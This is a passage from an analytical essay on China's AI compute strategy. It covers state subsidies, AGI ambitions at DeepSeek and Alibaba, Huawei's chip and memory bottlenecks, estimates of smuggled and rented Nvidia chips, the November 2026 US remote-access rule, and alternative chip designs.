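China's National AI Industry Investment Fund has 60 billion yuan, or about $8 billion, and requires provinces to add their own money. The Bank of China has announced a 1 trillion yuan programme that covers everything from chips to applications. Neither total shows how much goes towards AGI.

Local subsidies are easier to interpret. Many cities issue compute vouchers, which typically cover 30 to 60% of the cost of renting chips to train a model. A standard voucher is worth $140,000 to $200,000, and Hangzhou has offered up to $1.1 million. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, $1.1 million would rent one H100 chip for about 63 years. Training GPT-4 on one H100 would take about 670 years at full rated speed. Vouchers of this size help start-ups and users of AI, but they would barely affect a race to train the largest model. Hangzhou also pays companies 1 million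 yuan for making a model open source and 5 million yuan for products used in manufacturing and heavy industry.

The state's data centres are spread out too. According to American Affairs, Guizhou, a province that specialises in them, will have computing power equivalent to about 47,000 H100s in 2026, spread across more than fifty sites. That is about a quarter of what the American company xAI has at its Colossus site in Memphis, and less than half of the single 100,000-chip cluster in Harithas's counterstrategy. In July 2025 Xi questioned whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles.

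The most direct state investment in an AGI laboratory is small. DeepSeek's first outside funding round raised more than 50 billion yuan in 2026. Sinocism (2026) lists 20 billion from its founder, Liang Wenfeng, 10 billion from the internet company Tencent and 1 billion from the national AI fund. The state fund supplied at most 2% of the money. A government would not finance a crash programme this way, although Beijing can influence DeepSeek without owning much of it.

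All this evidence fits a focus on adopting AI much better than a sprint to AGI. Its main weakness is that it comes from programmes Beijing has chosen to publicise, so it would not show a concealed cluster of the kind Harithas imagines.

### What founders want and what they buy

China's AI founders are more ambitious than the country's plans. In July 2026, a transcript leaked of a meeting that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, held with potential investors in May. Feng (2026) reports in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* that DeepSeek did not confirm the transcript was genuine. But a month before the leak, Jiang (2026) had reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang repeatedly told investors he was committed to AGI.

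In the transcript, Liang describes AGI as DeepSeek's only main task and its products as by-products. In the near term, though, he aims only to follow the United States closely. The Hangzhou reporter 林 (2026), in *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻*, quotes him as wanting to shorten the gap to six months, then three, using a fraction of the compute. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* adds that he expects America to keep its lead in capability for now, and that he doesn't sound like someone racing against time. His researchers rarely work overtime and can spend about half their hours on their own projects.

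Even that target is demanding. In the simple model used earlier, where compute relative to need grows ninefold a year, a three-month lag corresponds to a compute ratio of only 1.7 to 1. If an American laboratory had ten times DeepSeek's compute, the low end of Lin's estimate, DeepSeek's algorithms would have to be nearly six times as efficient as the American laboratory's. DeepSeek would have to maintain that advantage while giving its models away, which makes its improvements easier to copy.

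Liang told the investors that he still believes in the American method of scaling, and that DeepSeek lacks the resources to build models as large as he thinks necessary. He thinks models also need the ability to keep learning after training, and he admits that DeepSeek doesn't yet know how to provide it.

In 2025 Alibaba's Wu called AGI only a starting point towards a superintelligence that improves itself, according to 北京商报's *云栖搭台 阿里AI等爆款* (2026). In September 2026 he predicted that machines would eventually do 99.9% of cognitive work, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold*. He also set a target of more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032. Goldman Sachs estimates the company's current capacity at five to six gigawatts.

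Alibaba is spending heavily to reach AGI. 叶 (2026) reports in *云栖观察｜阿里全栈AI攻坚之时* that the company had invested 190 billion yuan by the middle of 2026, half of a plan it announced in February 2025. Its capital spending in the second quarter of 2026 alone was about 67.7 billion yuan, more than the entire national AI fund. American cloud companies still spend far more. The four largest plan to spend an average of more than $160 billion each in 2026, while Citigroup's highest forecast for Alibaba in any year up to 2029 is 283 billion yuan, or about $42 billion.

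This spending would make sense even if Wu had no interest in superintelligence. He told investors in August that Alibaba could gain market share quickly only by building AI data centres, and its cloud customers want more capacity than it can supply. Pursuing superintelligence and selling computing services are both reasons to invest this way, so we can't tell from the spending which matters more to him.

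Liang and Wu are less unusual than Brookings suggests. The chief executive of Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, said in Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO* that AGI had been the company's goal since its founding. He wants a practical definition of AGI, however, and one common version requires only average human performance across a wide range of abilities. A company could meet that standard without gaining anything close to a century of dominance. Few of these leaders expect to be first. At the Beijing conference in January 2026, they put China's chance of taking the lead at no more than 20%, according to Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026).

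### Systems that improve themselves

Chinese laboratories are also automating their own research, which many American developers regard as the route to AGI. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max model spent a month designing experiments, checking data and diagnosing errors without human help, and completed 33 cycles of improvement. Media OutReach Newswire's *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the updated model's score on a combined index of AI tests rose from 40 to 45. Other training techniques also contributed to that gain.

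Qian describes similar work at the Shanghai Innovation Institute and MiniMax. The institute, a state-backed laboratory, built a system that feeds records of its own tool use back into training. The system found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI wrote 80% of its new code. Neither organization described its work as recursive self-improvement.

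Their silence doesn't show that they are hiding an AGI programme. Qian argues that automated coding and research save money whatever a company believes about AGI. This also means that a Chinese laboratory could make progress towards AGI as Americans understand it without declaring that aim, and analysts who search official documents for the word would miss that progress.

### What is left of the case for changing method

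The evidence fits a Chinese government that mainly wants AI adoption, needs to stay close behind the leader to achieve it, and supports AGI research without staking everything on it. American Affairs concludes that Beijing has not yet settled on one approach, which is compatible with this reading. If this reading is right, China has little reason to make a desperate gamble, because second place would still be worth keeping. It would do better to let American companies pay for the failed experiments and then repeat what worked.

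Denying China chips can push it towards other methods even if it only wants to stay close behind the leader. In the same simple model, a country willing to trail by a year can tolerate a compute gap of 9 to 1, far less than the 25 to 1 gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's output. With only its own chips, China would need better algorithms, different hardware or help from American models to stay within a year of the leader.

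Adoption is a separate reason to look for cheaper methods. Putting AI into most factories and offices takes an enormous amount of inference, so a chip or algorithm that halves the cost of an answer is worth having whoever reaches AGI first. This is a much stronger reason to pursue improvements that work soon and at scale than to pursue speculative approaches such as AI modelled on the brain.

Recursive self-improvement could upset China's strategy of staying close behind the leader, because the leader's advantage would keep growing. Beijing would then have to race from a worse position or accept the widening gap. Qian expects that even if Beijing were determined to race, it would not simply copy the American plan, because many Chinese scientists think AGI requires experience of the physical world. That belief suits a country with many factories and few advanced chips, and Qian suspects the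 compute shortage helped form it.

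## Building domestic clusters and obtaining American chips

The most direct response to a compute gap is to get more compute. The Chinese state and Chinese internet companies are building data centres, though good chips have been harder to obtain than money. They are trying to fill the data centres with Chinese chips, but Chinese companies also buy, rent and smuggle American ones.

### Subsidies, power and pressure to buy Chinese

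The national computing network links data centres across China so that customers in the crowded east can use capacity in the interior. In April 2026 the leadership made it one of six national infrastructure networks, alongside water and power grids. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) describes a layout of eight hubs, ten clusters and three zones that coordinate computing with electricity supply. Inner Mongolia and Xinjiang, for example, use their wind and solar power for local computing. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that some provinces were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used domestic chips.

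Xinhua puts China's AI computing capacity in June 2026 at 2,185 exaflops, up 177% in a year. If that figure counts 16-bit calculations, the increase equals about 1.4 million H100s. Huawei's output for 2025 and half its expected output for 2026 would come to 1.1 million at most. Either the official total includes many chips from other suppliers, or it uses a measure that gives a higher number.

Published investment totals also need careful interpretation. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported a draft plan to spend 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a network of AI data centres. According to Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, at least 80% of the technology would be domestic, and the state carriers China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the sites. But Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026)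 points out that officials had projected the same sum in January 2025, and describes the sum as small.

In July, China's economic planning agency gave a larger figure of 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) for 2026 to 2030, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). The agency expects most of this money to come from companies, and the two totals may overlap. Even the larger total averages $118 billion a year, less than a fifth of what the four largest American cloud companies plan to spend in 2026.

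The state also invests in chipmakers. Its third national semiconductor fund, Big Fund III, started in May 2024 and put $2 billion into CXMT, China's main memory manufacturer, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis study by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025). Schaefer's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* describes the plan's measures to get more out of existing hardware by sending work to underused data centres, and to stop local officials from wasting money on ill-considered new ones.

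Beijing also steers companies away from Nvidia. It restricted imports of the H20 after Washington allowed sales to resume in 2025, and few H200s have arrived since. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that about 40,000 H200s reached mainland China in the eleven months after Washington approved them. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), considered a scenario with 3 million H200s in 2026.

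McGuire thought China's refusal of H20s was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to obtain better chips. That explanation now looks weaker, because Washington approved a better chip and imports stayed low. American licence conditions may explain some of the shortfall. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to a Senate committee, suggested that some Chinese officials want to force laboratories to rely on Huawei. Others may be waiting for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, or may already be getting better chips by other means.

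### What limits Chinese chip production

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) makes most of China's advanced processors. It lacks EUV machines, so it has to print fine patterns in several passes on older equipment, which is slower and more prone to error. Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fits 224 million into the same area with the process it uses for Nvidia's Rubin chip.

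The share of dies that work, called the yield, is a further problem. If defects fall at random on a wafer (the silicon disc from which manufacturers cut dies), the yield is approximately

Y = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. Suppose D is 0.2. A die of 665 square millimetres then has a 26% chance of being free of defects, while one of 400 has a 45% chance. The smaller die gives about 70% more usable silicon per wafer.

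Huawei shrank the dies in its Ascend AI chips from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to about 400 in the 950, its 2026 chip. Both chips have two dies. Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason for the change. The smaller dies leave the 950 with less processing power on paper than the 910C.

For a time Huawei avoided SMIC's limits by using TSMC. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls, and that this stock supplied it through 2024 and 2025. SMIC has since expanded. Patel and colleagues expected its advanced lines to process 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, and calculated that a third of that would be more than enough to make millions of Ascend dies.

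High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is now the tighter limit. The United States announced controls on it on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance on 31 December. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates. Patel and colleagues estimate that China stockpiled 13 million foreign stacks in all, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

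CXMT is only starting to replace these imports. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT used 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and will use 30,000 a month in 2026 and 100,000 a month in 2028. Huawei also has to share this supply with other Chinese chip designers. In trade talks in 2025, Beijing asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM, but not those on lithography machines or on access to TSMC, which also suggests that HBM is in short supply.

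More memory alone would not let Huawei catch up with Nvidia. Epoch AI considers a case in which Huawei smuggles in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it can get from Chinese suppliers, at a cost of more than $40 billion. Huawei would still produce only 11% as much computing power as Nvidia, because by then Nvidia's chips should deliver about nine times as much computing power per gigabyte of memory.

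### How much Huawei will produce in 2026

Epoch AI arrives at its estimate of 1.5 million Huawei chips by working out where the memory for each one could come from:

- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs use a slower type of memory that Chinese factories can supply in quantity.
- 430,000 Ascend 910Cs use stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025.
- 240,000 Ascend 950DTs use Chinese HBM.
- 80,000 more 950DTs use smuggled HBM.

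Going by their specifications, Huawei's 950 has about half the processing power of an Nvidia H100, and its 910C has about three-quarters. Huawei's total is therefore equivalent to 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. Only 16% of Huawei's chips rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei's output | Share of American compute output |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire, median case | 1 million chips | Under 3% of Nvidia's |
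| McGuire, high case | 2 million chips | 4% of Nvidia's |
| Patel and colleagues, Chinese HBM only | 250,000 to 300,000 chips | Not given |
| Institute for Progress, cited by Feith | Equal to 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s | 1 to 2% of US production |
| Epoch AI, all memory | 1.5 million chips | Under 4% of Nvidia's |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 240,000 chips | About 0.5% of Nvidia's |

The chip counts differ by a factor of eight, mostly because the analysts made different assumptions about memory. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that the foreign stockpile would be gone by the end of that year, and they considered slower memory unsuitable for leading language models. Epoch AI's count of chips with Chinese HBM is almost the same as theirs, but its total is much higher because Huawei went ahead with the slower memory and the stockpile lasted longer.

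McGuire started from public estimates of Huawei's 2025 output, assumed growth, and doubled the result for the high case. This method doesn't count memory. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, compares Huawei with American production as a whole, which makes Huawei's share smaller.

None of these estimates includes China's other chip designers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that they have sold the equivalent of about 200,000 H100s in total, compared with 700,000 for Huawei. Adding them in that proportion would raise the Chinese total by roughly 30%, but China would still be producing only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia.

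### Joining many weaker chips

Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, while Nvidia's standard system joins 72 chips in one rack. On paper, the Huawei system matches the computing power of about 295 H100s, and a rack of 72 Nvidia B200s matches that of about 180. Huawei uses more than five times as many chips to get 1.6 times the computing power.

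All these chips, and the switches and optical links between racks, need electricity. The additional parts also take up floor space and break down more often than a single rack does. China can supply this power more easily than most countries. McGuire, who favours strict export controls, judges that China equals or surpasses the United States in electricity generation.

A large system is useful only if its chips stay busy. Utilisation, the fraction of rated speed that a job achieves, falls when chips wait for data. In the CloudMatrix, any chip can communicate with any other at full speed, even when all of them transmit at once. Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is due in late 2026 with up to 8,192 chips but lacks this capability.

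The SuperPoD has eight pods of 16 racks, with 64 chips in each rack. Neighbouring chips have fast direct links, but data for a distant chip passes through shared connections that can become congested. Huawei advertises that each chip can send one terabyte a second into the network, but the data may reach a distant chip at a much lower rate. By Epoch AI's figures for the chips, a full SuperPoD has the arithmetic power of about 1,200 Nvidia B300s, or 17 Nvidia racks.

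This layout suits models that are divided into sub-networks called experts, as many recent ones are. Each token passes through only a few experts. With more chips, each chip can hold fewer experts, so weak processors and limited memory matter less. The chips then exchange many very small messages, so performance depends on how quickly a chip can send and receive them rather than on how much data a link can carry. Epoch AI thinks good software could narrow Nvidia's practical lead on such work, but Huawei hasn't published the network measurements that would show whether it can.

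DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of an H100's performance, although its specifications suggest about 77%. DeepSeek also tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia chips.

Chip supply also limits how many large systems Huawei can build. Even under McGuire's high assumptions, Huawei could make fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027. Nvidia would make nearly 300,000 racks over the same period.

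### Concentrating compute in one laboratory

China's low total output matters less if Harithas is right that it needs only one laboratory with enough compute. How long this approach could work depends on how fast training runs grow. According to McGuire, the largest runs have grown by an average of 4.2 times a year since 2018. At that rate, three years of growth from GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations gives 1.6 × 10²⁷ for a leading model in 2026.

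An H100 working at 40% of its rated speed performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days. A run of that length would therefore need about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, and that number would grow 4.2-fold each year. This estimate extrapolates a trend and doesn't describe any actual model, but it broadly agrees with the CSIS paper's forecast of millions of chips by 2030.

ChinaTalk's estimate implies about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China in early 2026. The table adds Huawei's expected output of 880,000 for that year and a generous 1 million for 2027. It leaves out further imports and the output of smaller Chinese designers.

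| Year | Needed for a leading 90-day run | Available inside China at the start of the year | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.5 million | 1.8 million | 28% |
| 2027 | 2.1 million | 2.7 million | 78% |
| 2028 | 8.8 million | 3.7 million | 238% |

On these assumptions, China could match a leading training run in 2026 by concentrating its chips. In 2027 it would need most of the chips in the country, and in 2028 it would not have enough. Training for 180 days instead of 90 would halve the number of chips required, but China would still not have the 4.4 million needed in 2028.

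In practice a planner could not pool the whole stock, because a training run works best on identical chips in one place. China's 1.5 million H20s equal only about 224,000 H100s, and they are much better suited to inference than to training. Measured by processing power, the largest stock of a single chip that ChinaTalk lists is 650,000 Ascend 910Cs. If each has 60% of an H100's performance, as DeepSeek measured, together they would equal 390,000 H100s, about a fifth short of the 2026 requirement.

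American chips would work better than Chinese ones. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, comparable to everything xAI had at the time. If Beijing could gather them in one place, it could equip one laboratory on xAI's scale. But dealers often sold the chips in batches of a few hundred, and Nvidia doesn't service them.

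Beijing's limits on H200 imports also make it harder to concentrate computing power. In McGuire's scenario, four Chinese companies share 3 million H200s, enough for each to build a data centre nearly three times as powerful as xAI's Colossus was in late 2025.

Concentrating compute in one laboratory would leave less for other companies. The training run in the table takes 28% of the country's chips for three months, but the laboratory would also need compute for experiments beforehand and for users afterwards. If those took another 28%, one laboratory would occupy more than half the chips in China. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent would have to turn away customers, and factories and offices would have less compute for the adoption that AI Plus calls for. China would also rely on one laboratory's research judgement, whereas DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.AI now try different ideas.

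The state hasn't concentrated compute in this way so far. The national network sends separate jobs to idle data centres, which helps start-ups and companies that use AI but doesn't combine the data centres into one training cluster.

So China can do without parity in compute for a while if it only wants to train one leading model. Serving that model to a billion people would be harder, because the compute needed for inference grows with the number of users.

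### Smuggled chips

Smugglers generally buy restricted chips through intermediaries outside China and resell them inside the country. Nobody can count the chips directly, so Epoch AI estimated the total for 2024 and 2025 in two ways. For the first, it added up public allegations of chips diverted to China, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted that figure for claims that might be false and for undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of smuggling is detected. For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell.

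The first method gave 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide partly because few cases are large. Two of them, involving the American server maker Super Micro and the Singapore company Megaspeed, account for about 90% of the alleged diversions by computing power. In the Super Micro case, US prosecutors allege a scheme to divert servers worth $2.5 billion.

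SemiAnalysis has since published a higher figure. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, wrote in November that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, not counting the chips Nvidia weakened for the Chinese market. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this to up to 1.5 million chips by assuming one kilowatt per chip. The number of chips would be lower if the 1.5 gigawatts includes power for cooling and the rest of the server.

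Some of the supporting evidence comes from public trade statistics. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, report that China records 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China. The gap arises partly because China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where the product is shipped. A Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia therefore counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in the Chinese figures. The gap is good evidence that servers reach China through other countries, but it doesn't show what kind they are, and ordinary servers are legal.

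In 2026 the servers that came through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, more than the average for servers shipped to the United States. The analysts infer that these were AI servers, because only AI servers typically sell at that price. They value this trade at $11 billion or more for the year.

Legal H200s could account for part of that. At eight chips to a server, the 40,000 that Grunewald counts would fill 5,000 servers, worth about $2 billion at those prices. The remaining $9 billion is strong evidence of large-scale smuggling.

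The Super Micro case does not establish the full 1.5 gigawatts, however. Grunewald notes that the $2.5 billion of servers in that case would need more than 100 megawatts. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts of servers would cost up to $37 billion. The 1.5-gigawatt estimate presumably covers several years, and much of it depends on SemiAnalysis's private data. The firm believes re-exports from the United States are the largest source.

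### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed worked in the legal rental trade, and US officials suspect that it also took part in smuggling. Between 2023 and November 2025 it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more. It installed servers in South-East Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Such rentals were generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral.

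In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of the chips. If the other 50,000 all went to China, they would make up about a sixth of Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling. But Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

The American investigation began in 2024. *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) reports that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, a month after investigators asked for its sales records, and that the Justice Department later took charge of a criminal investigation. Singapore opened a separate inquiry in February 2025 into possible false declarations about server purchases.

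The case became a political scandal in November 2026. US officials suspected Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, of links to Chinese intelligence, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her, acknowledged a relationship with her. He resigned but had returned by early December. Singapore's government says its own inquiry is unrelated to espionage.

Jensen Huang had long maintained that there was no evidence of chip smuggling, but on 3 December he told senators he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written testimony, he said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). Five days later, the Justice Department charged an executive who had worked with Megaspeed for allegedly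 redirecting Nvidia chips to China (Holt, 2026, *DOJ charges exec who worked with Megaspeed for allegedly redirecting NVIDIA chips*).

### Renting chips abroad and the November 2026 rule

Remote access means using chips in another country over a network. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies could use about 1 million H100-equivalents this way in early 2026, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The largest uncertainty is the size of a cluster that Oracle and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, use together in Johor, Malaysia.

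Chinese companies can probably train large models on chips in overseas data centres. ChinaTalk doubts this because data takes time to travel between China and the data centre, but during training the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the building, so the distance matters little. Moonshot AI reportedly expects much longer gaps between major models if it loses overseas compute, which also suggests that such compute is important for development.

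Chinese companies may have owned some overseas chips outright. Feith describes an apparent gap in the rules that let their foreign subsidiaries buy servers with Blackwell chips after May 2025, when Washington stopped enforcing an earlier regulation without formally replacing it. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stated that such sales need a licence.

The bureau filed a broader rule for public inspection on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on publication three days later. Its stated purpose is to prevent companies from getting round the chip controls through data centres in third countries (BIS 2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster sets out the terms in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

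- **Large rentals.** Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide more than a set amount of compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo.
- **The threshold.** The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure behind H100-equivalents. An H100 scores just under 16,000, so the limit equals about 750 H100s or roughly three racks of B300s. Linked data centres count as one.
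- **Existing services.** Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.
- **Five more countries.** Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now require licences, with an exception for companies that have American headquarters.

A start-up could still rent enough chips below the threshold for small experiments, but not enough to train a leading model, since even GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips.

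Suppliers reacted quickly. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, and that banks suspended loans for related projects. Some data centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips.

The rule leaves a large gap because it applies only to chips exported or transferred abroad. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from China. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) had warned in May that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent in the United States instead. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives has passed, would let the Commerce Department regulate remote use of data centres both abroad and in the United States.

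### How much of China's compute depends on smuggling and renting

ChinaTalk adds up every channel to reach a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in early 2026.

| Channel | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | 16% |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | 32% |
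| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | 36% |

Smuggled and rented chips together come to 52%. Grunewald puts the share at "almost half", and Epoch AI's higher estimate for smuggling raises it to 55%. About half is therefore a reasonable figure, though the estimates for both channels are very uncertain. A second ChinaTalk study also reached a total of about 2.8 million by working backwards from the compute that Chinese models need for training and use.

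Washington could end China's remote access to American chips more easily than its use of smuggled ones, because the owner of a foreign data centre can cut off a customer, while smuggled chips keep working once they are in China. If the worldwide stock is about 20 million H100-equivalents, the figure ChinaTalk cites, the rest of the world would have about six times as much compute as China. Without China's remote access, it would have about ten times as much.

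Legal imports are nearly all American designs too, so Chinese chips supply only about a third of the compute that Chinese companies use. Even that third depends partly on foreign parts. The Ascend 910C supplies more than half of it, and a teardown found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, two South Korean companies.

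## Designing different chips

Smuggled and rented chips are American designs, and Washington can try to cut off China's access to them. Different designs could reduce China's need for the inputs it lacks, mainly EUV lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Some rearrange ordinary silicon and are already in production. Others compute with light or with the electrical resistance of memory cells, and are still in the laboratory.

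### Specialised chips

Nvidia's AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which can run almost any calculation that splits into parallel parts. A specialised chip, or ASIC, is designed for a narrower range of calculations. It devotes most of its area to multiplying matrices, the grids of numbers that hold a model's weights. This lets it do more arithmetic with the same silicon and power, but it may be poorly suited to future models.

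The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China's AI chip industry away from GPUs* cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that Huawei will have 62% of China's market for domestic AI chips in 2026, Cambricon 14%, and Baidu and Alibaba about 5% each. All four companies use specialised designs. Morgan Stanley also finds that Huawei's Ascend 950 and Cambricon's Siyuan 690 produce 50 to 150% more tokens a second than Nvidia's H20, though the H20 is a weak comparison because Nvidia deliberately limited its performance.

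Export controls explain only part of this shift. Huawei released its Ascend software in 2018, four years before the main controls. Google and Amazon also design specialised chips, though they are free to buy Nvidia's. Huawei has also moved back towards the GPU. Epoch AI points out that Huawei's 950 chip uses scarce chip area to support the programming style of Nvidia's CUDA.

A specialised chip still needs dense transistors and fast memory, so China would still face both of its main bottlenecks. Developing one is also a risky investment. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) gives the example of Tesla, which wound down its Dojo training chip in 2025. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, called the second generation an "evolutionary dead end".

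### Slower memory for the first stage of inference

Huawei's Ascend 950PR avoids HBM by specialising in prefill, the first stage of inference. During prefill, a chip processes the whole prompt at once, so it uses each weight it reads from memory for many tokens. During decode, the second stage, it has to read the weights again for every token of the answer.

Take the Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights, 22 billion of them active for each token, and store each weight in one byte. A prompt of 10,000 tokens needs about 4.4 × 10¹⁴ operations, at two per active weight per token. The 950PR performs 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.44 seconds. Its memory delivers 1.6 terabytes a second, so reading every weight once takes only 0.15 seconds, and faster memory would hardly help. (The model would need two such chips, which would halve both times.)

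In decode, by contrast, the chips must read 22 gigabytes for each token. Their memory delivers 1.6 terabytes a second, so one user can get at most 73 tokens a second. The 950DT has the same processor, but its HBM delivers 4 terabytes a second, which raises the limit to 182 tokens a second.

Huawei therefore saves its HBM for the 950DT. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR probably uses something close to LPDDR, the memory in phones and laptops. The 950PR was in mass production by early 2026, but it looks like a stopgap, because the memory specifications in Huawei's plans to 2029 show no sign of another chip like it. American companies can also divide the work this way. One of Nvidia's cheaper chips, the RTX Pro 6000, has almost the same arithmetic and memory speeds as the 950PR.

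### Stacking layers of logic

SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, cannot print much smaller transistors without EUV machines. Huawei's long-term answer is to stack transistors. Its LogicFolding technique divides a processor's circuits between two pieces of silicon and bonds one on top of the other, so that more transistors fit in the same area. Some signals then travel a short distance vertically instead of crossing the chip on a long wire.

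The two layers have to work as a single circuit, which takes far more connections than the solder bumps inside HBM can provide. Hybrid bonding can provide enough by joining copper pads directly. The Chinese memory manufacturer YMTC already uses it, and export controls don't cover most of the bonding machines. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of these machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter.

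Huawei is starting with its Kirin phone processor. It reports that the 2026 version has 54% more transistors per square millimetre and can either use 41% less power at equal performance or reach a 13% higher top speed.

A phone chip is much easier to stack than an AI chip. It uses perhaps 10 watts, while an AI chip uses hundreds, and its smaller die is less likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI assumes that 70% of the 137-square-millimetre dies for Kirin phone chips work. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. If a factory bonds two dies without testing them first, both have to work, so about half of the small stacks would succeed and about 1% of the large ones. For two 400-square-millimetre dies, the size used in the Ascend 950, the success rate would be about 12%. Testing each die first would avoid much of this loss, but the factory would then have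 to place the dies one by one.

The first Ascend chip with LogicFolding, the 990, is due in 2030. Nvidia's Feynman chip will reportedly use stacked logic in 2028, on TSMC's denser process.

| Chip | Year | Layers of logic | Million transistors per mm² of footprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 1 | 224 |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | 2026 | 1 | 113 |
| Huawei Kirin | 2026 | 2, in part | 238 |
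| Nvidia Feynman | 2028 | 2 | over 500 |
| Huawei Ascend 970 | 2028 | 1 | 137 |
| Huawei Kirin | 2030 | 2 or more | 292 |
| Huawei Kirin (target) | 2031 | not given | 400 |

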